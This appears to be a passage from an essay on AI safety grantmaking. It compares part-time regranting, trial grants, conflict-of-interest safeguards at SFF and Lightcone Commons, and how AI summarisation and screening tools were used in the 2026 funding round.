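Still, inviting an existing group to apply is much easier than creating a new one. If a new project takes 200 to 400 hours, as assumed earlier, a recommender's official 30 hours would barely cover the search for a founder. Someone who works one day a week has about 370 hours a year, enough to start one or perhaps two projects. Muehlhauser's objection is therefore strong against annual panels but weaker against part-timers who stay for several years and can spend their budget at any time.

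The best argument for regranting is that some experts will never accept a full-time post. A critic of Coefficient Giving, commenting under *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, said that many of the critic's preferred candidates would be interested in regranting alongside their current work. Even a day a week from a researcher who understands a neglected problem could be more useful than a full-time generalist's work on it, particularly if the funder supplies someone to handle budgets and contracts.

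Small budgets could also help a funder decide whom to hire. Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post proposed that Coefficient Giving let more people start with very small grants or part-time work, then give the best larger budgets and perhaps a permanent job. It could also refer applicants who narrowly miss a post to programmes like this.

If a candidate makes 20 trial grants of $10,000 and these do half as much good as the funder's normal grants, the trial costs the equivalent of $100,000. That is a lot more than a work test costs, but small compared with the loss from letting a poor judge allocate $30 million a year. The funder would also see how the candidate finds projects and advises applicants, which a seven-hour work test barely covers.

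The funder might not learn much about results. Twenty grants are few enough for luck to matter, and many won't produce clear results for a year or two. The candidate's written reasons for each grant would probably be more useful at first. Skill at finding $10,000 projects also may not carry over to building a $10 million organisation.

### When researchers fund their own field

People who know AI safety well enough to allocate its funding often work for, or are friends with, someone seeking it. Nate Soares, for example, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was on SFF's Main Track in 2025. MIRI got $1.6 million in that round. His track recommended $46,000 of it, and the Freedom Track recommended the rest. You'd expect this if Soares had no say over MIRI's grant, though the published totals don't show what each person recommended.

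The most common safeguards are disclosure, which Coefficient Giving requires of its grant investigators, and recusal, which the US National Science Foundation requires of borrowed academics. Recusal is easier on a panel, because if one of twelve recommenders withdraws from a decision, the other eleven can still make it. If a lone regrantor withdraws, nobody is left to decide on the application.

Recusal doesn't prevent researchers from supporting each other's groups or favouring their own kind of research. A funder could look for mutual support by comparing what recommenders' employers receive in years with and without their staff on the panel. This check requires knowing who the recommenders are, so outsiders can't do it for SFF, where three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous. But anonymity also protects recommenders from lobbying by friends and colleagues. Mowshowitz worries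 that control over money could distort what people tell him, although he says this hasn't happened at SFF.

Lightcone Commons relies more on openness among participants. By default, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's ranking, and they can challenge the reasons if the evaluator shares them. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. The platform also creates a conflict of interest, because evaluators earn more when funders trust them with more money, whether or not the grants do any good. Habryka runs the platform, chooses most of its evaluators and is one himself, while his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, depends on grants and got $1.3 million from SFF's 2025 round. Funders keep control of their money and can ignore his rankings, but it would be better if someone else chose the evaluators.

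### What AI systems do in 2026

SFF used AI in five to ten ways in its 2026 round, according to a commenter under *Lightcone Commons* who had evidently worked on the process. One tool suggests improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features of the notes that had been most useful in the past. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries because the applications were so long. Mowshowitz says the AI tools helped a lot and that better ones could still improve the process a lot.

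*SFF is very suboptimal* favours shorter applications that people actually read. SFF's operator fears that this would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with the serious ones for attention. The operator may be right, but applicants can now use AI to write a long application in minutes, so length is probably a worse filter than it used to be.

Lightcone Commons requires applicants to complete only four sections. Each application gets a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, and ratings of one to five stars from Habryka's staff. Evaluators also get AI tools and a generous allowance for using language models, which they can use as they choose. One commenter asked whether the staff's ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. AI summaries carry a similar risk, because twelve recommenders who read the same summary will all miss whatever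 it leaves out, so their judgements will be less independent than they appear.

AI could save a lot of time on sorting proposals. If a call attracts 500 proposals and AI cuts the first look at each from an hour to 15 minutes, a funder saves 375 hours, almost a third of the time one grantmaker spends on grantmaking in a year. AI would save much less time on active grantmaking. It can search for possible founders and draft a plan, but someone still has to persuade a founder to leave a good job, call people who have worked with them, and notice when the team doesn't get on.

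At both SFF and Lightcone Commons, people still decide which projects matter most and whose judgement to trust. SFF could check how far to rely on summaries by asking a few recommenders to rate 50 applications from summaries alone, and again after reading them in full. If the ratings hardly changed, recommenders could stop feeling guilty about not reading everything, but if they changed a lot, SFF would need shorter applications or more recommenders.
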